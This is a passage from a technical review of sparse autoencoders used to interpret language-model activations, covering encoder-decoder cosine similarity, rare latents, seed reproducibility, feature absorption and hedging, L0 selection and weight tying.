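| One-layer model | About 6,600, without the rare ones | 2,048 | 0.5 (median) | 0.83 |
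| Text embeddings | 9,216 | 1,536 | 0.57 (mean) | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16,384 | 3,584 | About 0.8 (mean), 0.55 in early layers | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 4,096 | Well below Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 |

All the measured values are below the baseline, and noise would only raise the baseline. The baseline also predicts a higher cosine for Llama than for Gemma, but the measured cosine is higher for Gemma. The number of latents per dimension therefore can't explain these angles.

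### What a cosine of 0.5 means

A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If the decoder directions were linearly independent and the encoder cancelled all interference exactly, the squared cosine would be the share of the decoder direction's squared length that lies outside the span of the other decoder directions. For a cosine of 0.5, 25% would lie outside the span, and for a cosine of 0.8, 64% would.

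This reading fails for an overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than dimensions. In Nanda's autoencoder, each common latent has more than 6,000 common neighbours in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Unless those neighbours lie in a smaller subspace, they span the whole space, and no encoder can achieve the exact cancellation that the 75% figure requires.

Exact cancellation of interference still doesn't match the measured cosine, even if we count only the latents that are active together. In the text-embedding autoencoder, each active latent has 63 active neighbours. If their directions were random, their span would contain about 63/1,536, or 4%, of the squared length of the latent's decoder direction. An encoder direction that cancelled their interference exactly would then have a cosine of 0.98 with the decoder direction, but the measured mean is 0.57. One reason for the difference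 is that a fixed encoder direction has to work with thousands of different sets of neighbours, while this calculation considers only one set.

The effect on noise is easier to interpret because it does not depend on dictionary size. As in the two-feature example, an encoder direction whose cosine with the decoder direction is c raises the noise variance of the reading from σ² to σ²/c². That is 4σ² for a cosine of 0.5, about 3.1σ² for 0.57 and 1.6σ² for 0.8. An encoder direction with a cosine of 0.5 therefore adds 3σ² of noise variance compared with projecting onto the decoder direction, and is worthwhile only if it lowers the squared error from interference by more than that.

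Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an encoder direction can tilt towards a low-variance direction with little effect on its projections. Suppose a latent's decoder direction is (1, 0) and its encoder direction is (1, 1.73), so their cosine is 0.5. If the inputs have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between the two, the projections onto the encoder and decoder directions have a correlation of 0.985. The projections can therefore be nearly identical even when the cosine is low. Correlating them over real activations would show how much the tilt matters.

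### Why the cosines fall below the random baseline

A commenter on Nanda's post found that decoder directions are spread less evenly than random ones, contrary to the baseline's assumption. Across pairs of common latents, the cosines between decoder directions had a variance of 0.002, compared with about 0.0005 for random directions, so the average squared overlap was about four times as large as chance would give.

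Uneven overlap makes activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the best linear readout gives more weight to the directions with less variance. Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 along a quarter of the dimensions and 100 along the rest, and a decoder direction has equal weight on every dimension. The best linear readout divides each weight by the variance, so the high-variance dimensions get one hundredth of the weight of the others. Its cosine with the decoder direction is 0.51, close to Nanda's median.

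The calculation shows that uneven variance alone could produce such a low cosine, even without a close neighbour. This may be why the text-embedding paper found only a slight correlation between a latent's cosine and its similarity to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour is only one of the contributors to the variance along each direction, and the readout depends on all of them.

### Rare latents that share an encoder direction

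Unlike the rest, the latents that Nanda left out of the median nearly all had almost the same encoder direction, with 97.5% having a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely.

Nanda trained a second autoencoder from a different random seed and found the same shared encoder direction, with a cosine of 0.96 between the two group averages. This suggested that the direction reflected something real in the language model, but Nanda could not identify it. The direction did not match a small set of neurons, the average activation or the directions of greatest variation, and the inputs that scored highest along it had no obvious theme. When Nanda kept the weights perpendicular to this direction during training, a new group of rare latents formed around another direction.

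These latents also contribute little to the reconstruction. Nanda replaced the layer's real activations with the reconstruction and measured how much of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions remained. Removing the rare latents lowered this share only from 92% to 91%.

A commenter suggested that the rare latents were gradually ceasing to fire. If a latent is useless, the loss is lowest when it fires as rarely as possible, so training would move its encoder direction and bias toward a boundary that leaves nearly all the data on the side where it doesn't fire. The best such boundary depends on the data and not on the random seed, so many useless latents would converge on the same encoder direction, both within a training run and across runs. If several boundaries work almost equally well, latents prevented from using one would move to another.

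The gradients of the loss show why this would align the encoder directions but not the decoder directions. Suppose that a latent with encoder direction e and decoder direction d fires with activation f on an input x, measured from b_dec. Let r = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. With an L1 penalty, the gradients for this input are

- for e: (λ − 2 d·r) x
- for d: −2 f r

If a latent's decoder direction d doesn't help reconstruct x, then d·r is close to zero on average, and gradient descent moves the latent's encoder direction e by a small multiple of −x. The encoder directions of useless latents that fire on similar inputs therefore all turn the same way. Their decoder directions move along r, which differs from input to input, and hardly move when f is small.

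Some evidence supports this account. Bricken and colleagues found a similar group of very rare latents, almost none of them interpretable, and more of these stopped activating as training continued. They thought the group came from autoencoder training rather than from the language model. The dot products between encoder and decoder directions are close to 1 for their common latents but spread roughly evenly around zero for the rare ones, as one would expect if the two directions were unrelated.

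Other details fit this account less well. Bricken and colleagues' rare latents have large negative biases, which would help keep them from firing, but the commenter found no such difference in Nanda's autoencoder. The account also predicts that these latents become steadily rarer, but late in training Nanda saw many of them fire more often, reaching between one token in 30,000 and one in 10,000. This increase is hard to interpret because Nanda was resetting the rarest latents every 120 million tokens. As a cleaner test, the commenter proposed leaving some of the rare latents out of the resets and tracking how often they fire.

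### Distributions with two peaks

Because the rare latents are so different, an average cosine can mislead. A mean of 0.5 could come from an autoencoder in which every latent has a cosine of 0.5, and so uses different directions for detection and representation. It could also come from one in which half the latents have a cosine of 1 and the rest, whose encoder and decoder directions are unrelated, might be useless.

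*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* cites a 2025 workshop paper by Brzozowski, *Bimodality of Sparse Autoencoder Features is Still There and Can Be Fixed*, as independent evidence that alignment between encoder and decoder directions follows a two-peaked pattern. Brzozowski regards this pattern as a fault that better training can remove, as the paper's title indicates.

A simple constraint shows how training could remove a peak near zero. For each latent, let training adjust a free vector u and set

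e = d + u − (u·d) d.

Since d has length one, the last two terms leave only the part of u perpendicular to d. The dot product of e and d is therefore always 1, but e can still tilt as far as needed to avoid interference. The encoder has no more weights than before. The constraint rules out latents whose encoder and decoder directions are unrelated, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining latents correspond to features of the model.

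An older study, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, also found two peaks, but in the similarity between dictionaries of different-sized autoencoders. The autoencoders were all trained on one layer of a very small language model. For each direction in a smaller dictionary, the study recorded the highest cosine with any direction in a larger one. These cosines clustered near 0.3 and near 1, where the larger dictionary contained almost the same direction.

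The similarities in the lower cluster were almost identical to those between random vectors, so those directions had no real counterpart in the larger dictionary. These unmatched directions became more common as dictionaries grew. More than 90% of the directions in a dictionary of 256 had a close counterpart, but fewer than 25% did in a dictionary of 4,096. The number of matched directions still rose, but more slowly than the number of unmatched ones.

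Bricken and colleagues suspected that very rare latents accounted for part of the lower cluster. Nanda had already removed such latents, so they can't account for his two peaks at 0.5 and 0.75.

### Do both directions reproduce across random seeds?

If the difference between encoder and decoder directions comes from the structure of the activations, it should reappear when training starts from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. The main pair were TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, for one layer of Pythia-160M.

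Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two autoencoders requires pairing the latents of one with those of the other. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, running it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs paired it with the same latent and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 each time.

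By this standard, the pair shared only 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Latents with similar decoder directions in both autoencoders usually had similar encoder directions too, and when the two runs gave a latent different partners, both cosines were usually low. Nanda's rare latents are an exception, since their encoder direction reappeared with a new seed but their decoder directions were scattered. The gradients above suggest a reason for the difference, since the L1 penalty pulls useless encoder directions into alignment and a TopK autoencoder doesn't have that penalty.

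The matching results can also help to show whether the tilt of an encoder direction is random. Suppose that two autoencoders learn the same decoder direction for a latent, and that each encoder direction has a cosine of c with it but tilts away in an unrelated random direction. The cosine between the two encoder directions is then about c². If c is 0.57, this is only 0.32, far below the matching threshold of 0.7. With random tilts, c would have to be at least 0.84 to reach the threshold. If shared latents had encoder-decoder cosines well below 0.84, their tilts would have to be partly the same in both autoencoders, which would be good evidence that the activations determine them. This test requires encoder-decoder cosines and encoder-encoder cosines from the same autoencoders.

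A latent that doesn't reappear in another training run can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each latent and use the explanation to predict which texts would activate it. Shared latents scored higher on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and predictions based on its explanation were right about 87% of the time. The latent it was matched with in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated. Each training run may therefore find a different subset of the interpretable directions.

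The overlap between autoencoders trained with different seeds depends on how they are trained. Adding latents or allowing more of them to be active lowered it, and longer training raised it. On GPT-2, autoencoders with an L1 penalty, both standard and Gated, overlapped more across seeds than TopK ones did. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to a loss with many local minima, and suggest that TopK makes the problem worse by abruptly switching latents on and off.

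### How starting weights affect the cosine

Training changes the angle between encoder and decoder directions gradually, so the final cosine can depend partly on the initial weights. The text-embedding autoencoder started with each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, a cosine of 1. Paulo and Belrose also started with parallel directions, by initialising the decoder as the transpose of the encoder. Bricken and colleagues used a standard random initialisation, which gives a cosine close to 0 if the two matrices are drawn separately.

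The text-embedding result is more convincing because its mean cosine of 0.57 can't be left over from initialization. Training had to move the encoder and decoder directions apart to reach it. A high cosine is harder to interpret in an autoencoder that starts at 1, since it may mean either that tilting the encoder would have helped little or that training ended before the encoder had tilted fully.

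Initialization matters most for latents that rarely fire. A latent's weights receive gradients from the reconstruction error only on inputs where it fires, so the cosine between a very rare latent's encoder and decoder directions may stay close to its initial value. A useless latent could then have a cosine near 1 if the two directions were initialized to be the same, or near 0 if they were initialized independently. A high cosine is therefore a sign of a working latent only if the directions did not start out aligned.

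A similar problem affects common latents along directions in which the activations hardly vary. The gradient for an encoder vector is a multiple of the input, so training barely changes the vector's component along those directions. If the encoder was initialized randomly, that component stays random and lowers the cosine with the decoder, although it barely affects what the latent detects. If the encoder was initialized as the decoder's transpose, the component still matches the decoder's unless the decoder changes.

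Resetting silent latents during training can leave an autoencoder with some latents whose encoder and decoder directions started out unrelated and others whose directions started out identical. Bricken and colleagues reset a silent latent by pointing both directions along an input that the autoencoder had reconstructed badly, so the cosine between them restarted at 1. They made the encoder vector only a fifth as long as the average for active latents so that the latent would fire weakly at first.

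Even the layers of Gemma Scope are not fully independent measurements. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection began from the same random seed. Separating the effect of the starting weights from that of the activations would require training the same autoencoder on the same data from both a random and a transposed start, then checking whether the cosines converge. The published figures can't separate these effects because the autoencoders also differ in their activations, size, sparsity rule and length of training.

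## Can the gap between encoder and decoder be a sign of error?

Nanda and *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* attribute low cosine similarity between encoder and decoder directions to encoders avoiding interference. An error called absorption also lowers the similarity. In absorption, a general latent does not activate on some inputs that contain its feature, because the decoder direction of a more specific latent already includes that feature. This can happen even when the two features' directions are orthogonal and there is no interference to avoid.

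### Absorption between two perpendicular features

Suppose feature 0 means "this word starts with S" and feature 1 means "this word is 'short'", so feature 1 never occurs without feature 0. Let their directions be g_0 = (1, 0) and g_1 = (0, 1), and let each have strength 1 when present. The activation vector is then g_0 for most words that start with S, and g_0 + g_1 for "short".

The natural dictionary has one latent per feature, with encoder and decoder directions both equal to the feature's direction. An absorbing dictionary looks like this instead:

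- latent 0: encoder g_0 − g_1, decoder g_0
- latent 1: encoder g_1, decoder g_0 + g_1

| Input | x | Activations, one latent per feature | Activations, absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly, but the absorbing one needs only one active latent for "short" instead of two, so any penalty on the number of active latents favours it. An L1 penalty favours it too, though by less than in the table if decoder directions must have length one. The vector g_0 + g_1 has length 1.41, so latent 1 must then fire at 1.41 for "short", compared with a total activation of 2 in the natural dictionary.

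*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves that partial absorption also lowers an L1 penalty, and that more absorption lowers it further. In the proof, latent 0 has the encoder g_0 − δg_1 and latent 1 has the decoder g_1 + δg_0, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the total activation on "short" falls steadily as δ rises. The proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions, but if they have length one, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls as δ rises. The number of active latents, in contrast, stays at two until δ reaches 1.

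No term in the loss penalises absorption here. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the language model's behaviour, and absorption leaves that term unchanged.

Each absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.71 between its encoder and decoder directions, so a low cosine alone is not enough to conclude that an encoder is reducing interference. Latent 0's cosine falls further when more words absorb feature 0. With three such words, its encoder direction becomes g_0 − g_1 − g_2 − g_3, which has a cosine of 0.5 with g_0, the same as Nanda's median.

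### Does training find the absorbing solution?

Chanin and colleagues tested this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each of strength 1, and an L1 autoencoder with four latents. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When the features occurred independently, the encoder and decoder directions both matched the true feature directions. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the autoencoder learned the absorbing solution for that pair but still recovered features 2 and 3 correctly. At these rates, absorption reduces the pair's average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25.

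Two variations produced partial absorption, in which the general latent fires too weakly rather than not at all. In the first, the strength of feature 0 varied slightly around 1. In the second, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases.

| Variation | True coefficients of features 0 and 1 | Activations of their latents |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of feature 0 varies | 1, 1 | 0.22, 1.27 |
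| | 0.9, 1 | 0.12, 1.27 |
| | 0.75, 1 | 0, 1.26 |
| Feature 1 sometimes occurs alone | 1, 1 | 0.67, 1.05 |
| | 0, 1 | 0, 0.95 |

A single latent adds the two features in a fixed ratio, so it can't reproduce them when the ratio varies. The general latent makes up the difference. The first three rows fit the formula above with δ = 0.78. The general latent's activation is the strength of feature 0 minus 0.78, or zero if that is negative, and the specific latent's activation is about √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27.

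In the second variation, δ is only about a third, because absorption now causes reconstruction error. When feature 1 occurs alone, its latent still adds about 0.3 units of feature 0, which isn't there. A stronger L1 penalty can outweigh this error. When Chanin quadrupled the penalty in this setting, the general latent no longer fired when both features were present.

Absorption doesn't depend on the L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active latents per input, trained on 12 perpendicular features. Absorbing one feature into another leaves room for another active latent, which the autoencoder can use to reconstruct something else.

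Chanin then added superposition by placing ten features in nine dimensions, with cosine similarities of about 0.1 in magnitude between them. Feature 1 still occurred only with feature 0, and absorption appeared again. The encoder direction for feature 0 pointed partly away from feature 1 and also reduced interference from the other eight features, so a single encoder direction can show both absorption and interference management.

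Tying the weights removed absorption in both settings, and the autoencoders recovered the true directions. The two-feature example shows why. If latent 0's encoder direction has to equal its decoder direction, g_0, its projection is 1 for "short" and for every other word starting with S, so no bias can turn the latent off for one and not the other. With ten features in nine dimensions, however, the tied autoencoder no longer reconstructed its inputs perfectly.

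### A latent that misses the word "short"

The example of "short" comes from a real autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues studied how autoencoders represent the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. This task is a useful test because the correct answer is always known. They prompted the model for a word's first letter, recorded the activation vector at the word, and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope autoencoders.

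In one autoencoder for layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. To check that the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero and measured how far the score for "S" fell relative to the average for other letters. It fell by more than 6 points, while setting any other latent to zero changed it by less than 0.5. The large effect disappeared when they removed the probe direction from latent 1085's contribution before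 setting the latent to zero. The model therefore used the "starts with S" part of a latent that appeared to be only about the word "short".

### Measuring how often it happens

A latent can miss part of a concept without absorption, because a large autoencoder often divides one concept among several latents. In one autoencoder, for example, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase L and another on words starting with a capital L. This feature splitting is less of a problem than absorption because the two latents together still cover the concept.

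Chanin and colleagues designed their measure to exclude such cases:

1. Find the latent that best predicts the letter. Add further latents as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each word, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the score for the correct letter.
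4. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent leads the next by at least 1 point and its cosine with the probe is above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. Every autoencoder they tested showed some absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with the number of latents and with sparsity.

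These rates are probably too low, because the measure leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so changing the original word's activation has little effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, replaces the removal step with projections onto the probe direction. The projections work at every layer but don't show that the model uses the absorbed component.

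### Designs that reduce absorption

Matryoshka autoencoders counter absorption by applying a separate loss to the first group of latents. If a general latent in this group failed to activate on "short", the group's reconstruction would lack the S component and the loss would rise. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a toy model in which a standard autoencoder's general latents failed to activate whenever a specific feature was present, and the Matryoshka design avoided this.

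*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each specific latent to a general one and lets the specific latent fire only when the general one does, which rules out full absorption between the two. In tests on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80, tree and Matryoshka autoencoders both had much less absorption than TopK. The tree's rigid structure left more latents that never fired.

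MP-SAE, the matching-pursuit design, has no encoder weights. It reconstructed the activations best but did significantly worse than TopK on absorption. In the two-feature example, matching pursuit with the absorbing decoder would select latent 0 for (1, 0) and latent 1 for (1, 1), and would reconstruct each input exactly in one round. Absorption can therefore occur in an autoencoder that has no encoder direction to compare with the decoder.

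*C²R* (2026) adds a penalty on redundant latents, weighted by the squared cosine between their decoder directions. This weighting directs the penalty at absorbing pairs, but it could also affect latents that represent two real features with overlapping directions. *C²R* examined 4,555 pairs of latents affected by absorption at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) replace single decoder directions with small groups of directions that span a subspace, and apply sparsity to the groups. They report less absorption than in standard autoencoders on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but reconstruction was worse in comparisons on GPT-2 with matched budgets.

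### Hedging leaves the two directions aligned

Some errors affect the encoder and decoder equally, so the cosine between them stays high. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe one that arises when an autoencoder has too few latents. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, training mixes some of the other into that latent because this lowers reconstruction error.

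Suppose that, in the earlier pair of features, feature 0 occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with feature 1 on another 5%, but there is only one latent. If the latent's encoder and decoder both point along g_0, it fails to reconstruct feature 1 on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting both to the direction (1, 0.24) lowers the error to 0.038, the minimum for a single direction with tied weights and no biases. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an autoencoder on data with these rates. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent's cosine with feature 1 was about a quarter of its cosine with feature 0, as the calculation predicts.

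The latent in this calculation points 13 degrees away from the true feature, yet its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 1. When feature 1 was less likely when feature 0 was present, the latent acquired a negative component of feature 1 instead of a positive one. A stronger L1 penalty did not help in either case, because neither mixture makes the latent fire more often. The stronger penalty did help when the features were positively correlated but feature 1 could also occur alone.

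*Feature Hedging* tests for hedging in autoencoders trained on language models by adding 64 latents to them and continuing the training. If an old latent's decoder direction included a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component once the feature has its own latent. The measure compares the change in the old latents' decoder directions with the change in a copy trained for equally long without new latents, and subtracts the value expected for random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

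In one case, the new latent responded to links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median cosine of 0.94 between encoder and decoder directions for selected latents of a Pythia-160M autoencoder, and concludes that hedging could not explain its results. The paper describes hedging as a mismatch between the two directions, but hedging as originally defined affects both alike, so it is compatible with a cosine of 0.94. The high cosine is better evidence against strong absorption in those latents, though it could partly reflect the starting weights, since Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders for the same model started with the two directions parallel.

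Zhang and colleagues also use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a single direction for a whole family, such as fruit, replaces the separate directions for apple, banana and pear. Their theory predicts when this lowers the loss under a sparsity penalty, but not when a general latent will miss particular words.

Changing the number of latents can't remove both errors, because absorption gets worse with more latents and hedging gets worse with fewer. Matryoshka autoencoders have the same problem, since their first group is in effect a very small autoencoder. Absorption adds a negative component of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds a positive one. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes balancing the two by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss.

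In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the smaller group made the errors almost cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, with five nested groups, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both the standard and the ordinary Matryoshka designs, while keeping absorption low. But a single weight can't balance every pair of features.

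### Too few active latents

An autoencoder with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the others. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a component of feature 0, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, the added components were negative too.

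A larger experiment used 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while at an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features. Yet at an L0 of 5, the autoencoder with incorrect latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. Anyone comparing autoencoders by reconstruction error at the same L0, as much of the literature does, would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary.

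Raising L0 later in training may not correct the latents learned when it was too low. Autoencoders whose L0 started at 2 and gradually increased to 11 still had many incorrect latents, whereas those whose L0 started at 20 and decreased recovered the features.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked in the decoder for signs that an autoencoder's L0 is wrong. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions should overlap more. In the toy model, the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. They also measured how strongly activation vectors project onto the decoder directions of latents that should be inactive. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they used this second measure to estimate an L0 of about 200 to 250, close to the L0 at which the latents performed best on more than 100 classification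 tasks. Most public autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

The first-letter experiments suggest lower L0 values. The best single latent for each letter was most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second, although the best L0 varied by letter. A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, the projections in *Sparse but Wrong* suggested that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed.

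### Interference or absorption?

You can't tell from the weights of two latents whether their encoder is cancelling interference or absorbing a feature. Suppose a network's two true features have directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), whose cosine ρ is 0.71. The rule for exact cancellation, d_1 − ρd_2, gives encoder directions parallel to (1, −1) and (0, 1). The absorbing solution has the same encoder directions, but there the true features are perpendicular.

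| Case | True feature directions | Decoder directions | Encoder-decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference managed correctly | Cosine of 0.71 | Correct | 0.71 |
| Full absorption | Perpendicular | One includes both features | 0.71 |
| Hedging with one latent | Perpendicular | 13 degrees from feature 0 | 1 |

Absorption therefore predicts the same link between close neighbours and low encoder-decoder cosines that *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* attributes to interference. In both cases, two latents whose decoder directions have a cosine of ρ have encoder-decoder cosines of √(1 − ρ²). It may also be impossible to tell the two explanations apart from the network's activation vectors. Inputs that are always exactly (1, 0) or (1, 1) could come from one feature that sometimes accompanies another, or from two overlapping features that never occur together.

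Latents may also have similar decoder directions because they represent parts of the same feature. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that some features, such as the months of the year, occupy a subspace of several dimensions, and that an L1 penalty encourages an autoencoder to cover that subspace with more directions than it needs.

The measured cases suggest that a single absorbed feature usually has a small effect on the encoder-decoder cosine. The example with a cosine of 0.71 assumes equally strong features, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510. If the specific feature is five times as strong as the general one, the absorbing latent's decoder direction is parallel to g_0 + 5g_1, and the general latent's encoder direction is g_0 − 0.2g_1. The two decoder directions then have a cosine of 0.20, and each latent's encoder-decoder cosine is 0.98. It would take 75 such absorbed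 features to lower the general latent's encoder-decoder cosine to 0.5.

A general latent such as "starts with S" could have that many exceptions, since many words start with S and each could have its own latent. The specific latent for one of those words would have to absorb 75 features, which is much less likely. On this estimate, absorption can explain very low cosines for some general latents, but probably not a median of 0.5 across a whole dictionary. The estimate comes from one pair of latents, and the strength of a latent only roughly indicates the strength of a feature.

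Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between encoder and decoder might help detect absorption, but note that it may have other causes. One way to find possible cases is to look for inputs that project strongly onto a latent's decoder direction but not onto its encoder direction. In the absorbing example, "short" has a projection of 1 onto latent 0's decoder direction and 0 onto its encoder direction. But an input that contains only a feature overlapping with the latent's feature produces a similar pattern when the encoder is working correctly. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the latent's feature is present.

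The first-letter task provides that knowledge, and it could separate the two explanations as follows.

1. Choose a general latent, such as "starts with S", and a close neighbour in the decoder.
2. Collect words that start with S, and divide them according to whether the neighbour fires.
3. Match the two groups on the probe's reading, so that the feature is about equally strong in both.
4. Compare the general latent's activations between the groups.

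If the encoder is only cancelling interference, the general latent should fire equally strongly in both groups. If the neighbour has absorbed the feature, the general latent should fire more weakly or not at all when the neighbour fires. Removing the neighbour's component along the probe direction would show whether the model uses the absorbed part, as it did for "short". After repeating this for many concepts, one could exclude the absorbing pairs and check whether close neighbours are still associated with low cosines. If they are, absorption can't be the whole explanation.

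Synthetic data allows a cleaner version of the test because we can vary overlap and co-occurrence separately. In Chanin's experiments, perpendicular features produced no gap when they occurred independently, but they did produce one when they formed a hierarchy. The experiments also included overlapping features in a hierarchy, where interference and absorption are both present. Adding overlapping features that occur independently, with the same directions and firing rates, would show how much of the gap interference produces without absorption.

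## Should the encoder and decoder share weights?

If a difference between encoder and decoder directions can hide errors such as absorption, one remedy is to tie the weights. A tied autoencoder uses the transpose of its decoder matrix as its encoder matrix, so each latent has the same direction for encoding and decoding. The biases remain separate. Few recent autoencoders use this design, though *Feature Hedging* (Chanin et al.) still includes it.

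### How untied weights became standard

Weight tying is older than interpretability research. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) traces it to 2007, when Bengio and colleagues stacked autoencoders to build deep networks and considered tying the weights to restrict capacity.

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights for three other reasons. They expected the directions that detect and define a feature to be the same or nearly so. Tying also halves the memory an autoencoder needs, and it removes any doubt about which of a latent's two directions to interpret. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to, but some loss on activations from the model's MLP layers, where each entry is the output of one neuron.

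Bricken and colleagues used separate matrices the same year, and Nanda, replicating their work, argued for keeping them separate. Both studies used MLP activations, where Cunningham and colleagues had found that tying the weights did some harm. Most later designs, including those for the residual stream, kept the matrices separate.

(Papers on gated autoencoders also mention tying, but they mean something else. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the two halves of the encoder share weights with each other, and letting them differ made performance slightly worse.)

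### What happens when a latent is subtracted

Another argument for tying concerns ablation, in which a researcher subtracts a latent's contribution from the activation vector to see how the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a latent with bias b fires on x with activation

f = e·(x − b_dec) + b.

Its contribution is f d, so the altered vector is x − f d. Running the encoder again gives the latent a pre-activation of

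e·(x − f d − b_dec) + b = f − f (e·d) = f (1 − e·d).

Suppose we subtract a latent's whole contribution from the input and run the encoder again. With tied weights and a unit-length decoder direction, the dot product e·d of the latent's encoder and decoder directions is 1, so the new pre-activation is exactly zero and the latent switches off. With untied weights, e·d can take other values, and if it is 0.7, the latent still fires at 30% of its original strength.

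This advantage depends on the dot product, not the angle. In the two-feature example, e_1 = (1, −0.75) lies 37 degrees from d_1 = (1, 0), but their dot product is 1, so latent 1 switches off as completely as a tied latent would. Common latents in Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder also have dot products close to 1, so tying would help them little. It would matter more for the rare latents, many of which have dot products near zero and would keep firing almost as before without tying.

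Subtracting a latent's contribution from an activation may leave some of its feature behind, even if the latent switches off. For example, if a tied latent has a bias of −0.3 and the activation's projection onto its unit direction d is 1.5, the latent fires at 1.2. Subtracting 1.2 d leaves a projection of 0.3. The bias cancels this in the autoencoder, so the latent is off, but the 0.3 is still present in the activation that the language model uses.

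The subtraction also changes the pre-activation of every other latent j by −f (e_j·d). The table shows the effect of removing latent 1 from x = (2.6, 0.8), which contains two units of feature 1 and one of feature 2. The decoder directions are correct in both cases, and there are no biases.

| Encoder | Activations before | Vector after removing latent 1 | Activations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied (d_1 and d_2) | 2.6, 2.2 | (0, 0.8) | 0, 0.64 |
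| Untied (e_1 and e_2) | 2, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0, 1 |

Ablation is cleaner with the untied encoder here, because it removes feature 1 exactly and leaves the reading of feature 2 correct. In the tied case, interference had inflated latent 1's activation to 2.6, so the subtraction removes 0.6 units too much of feature 1. This leaves a negative amount of feature 1 in the vector, which no natural input would produce.

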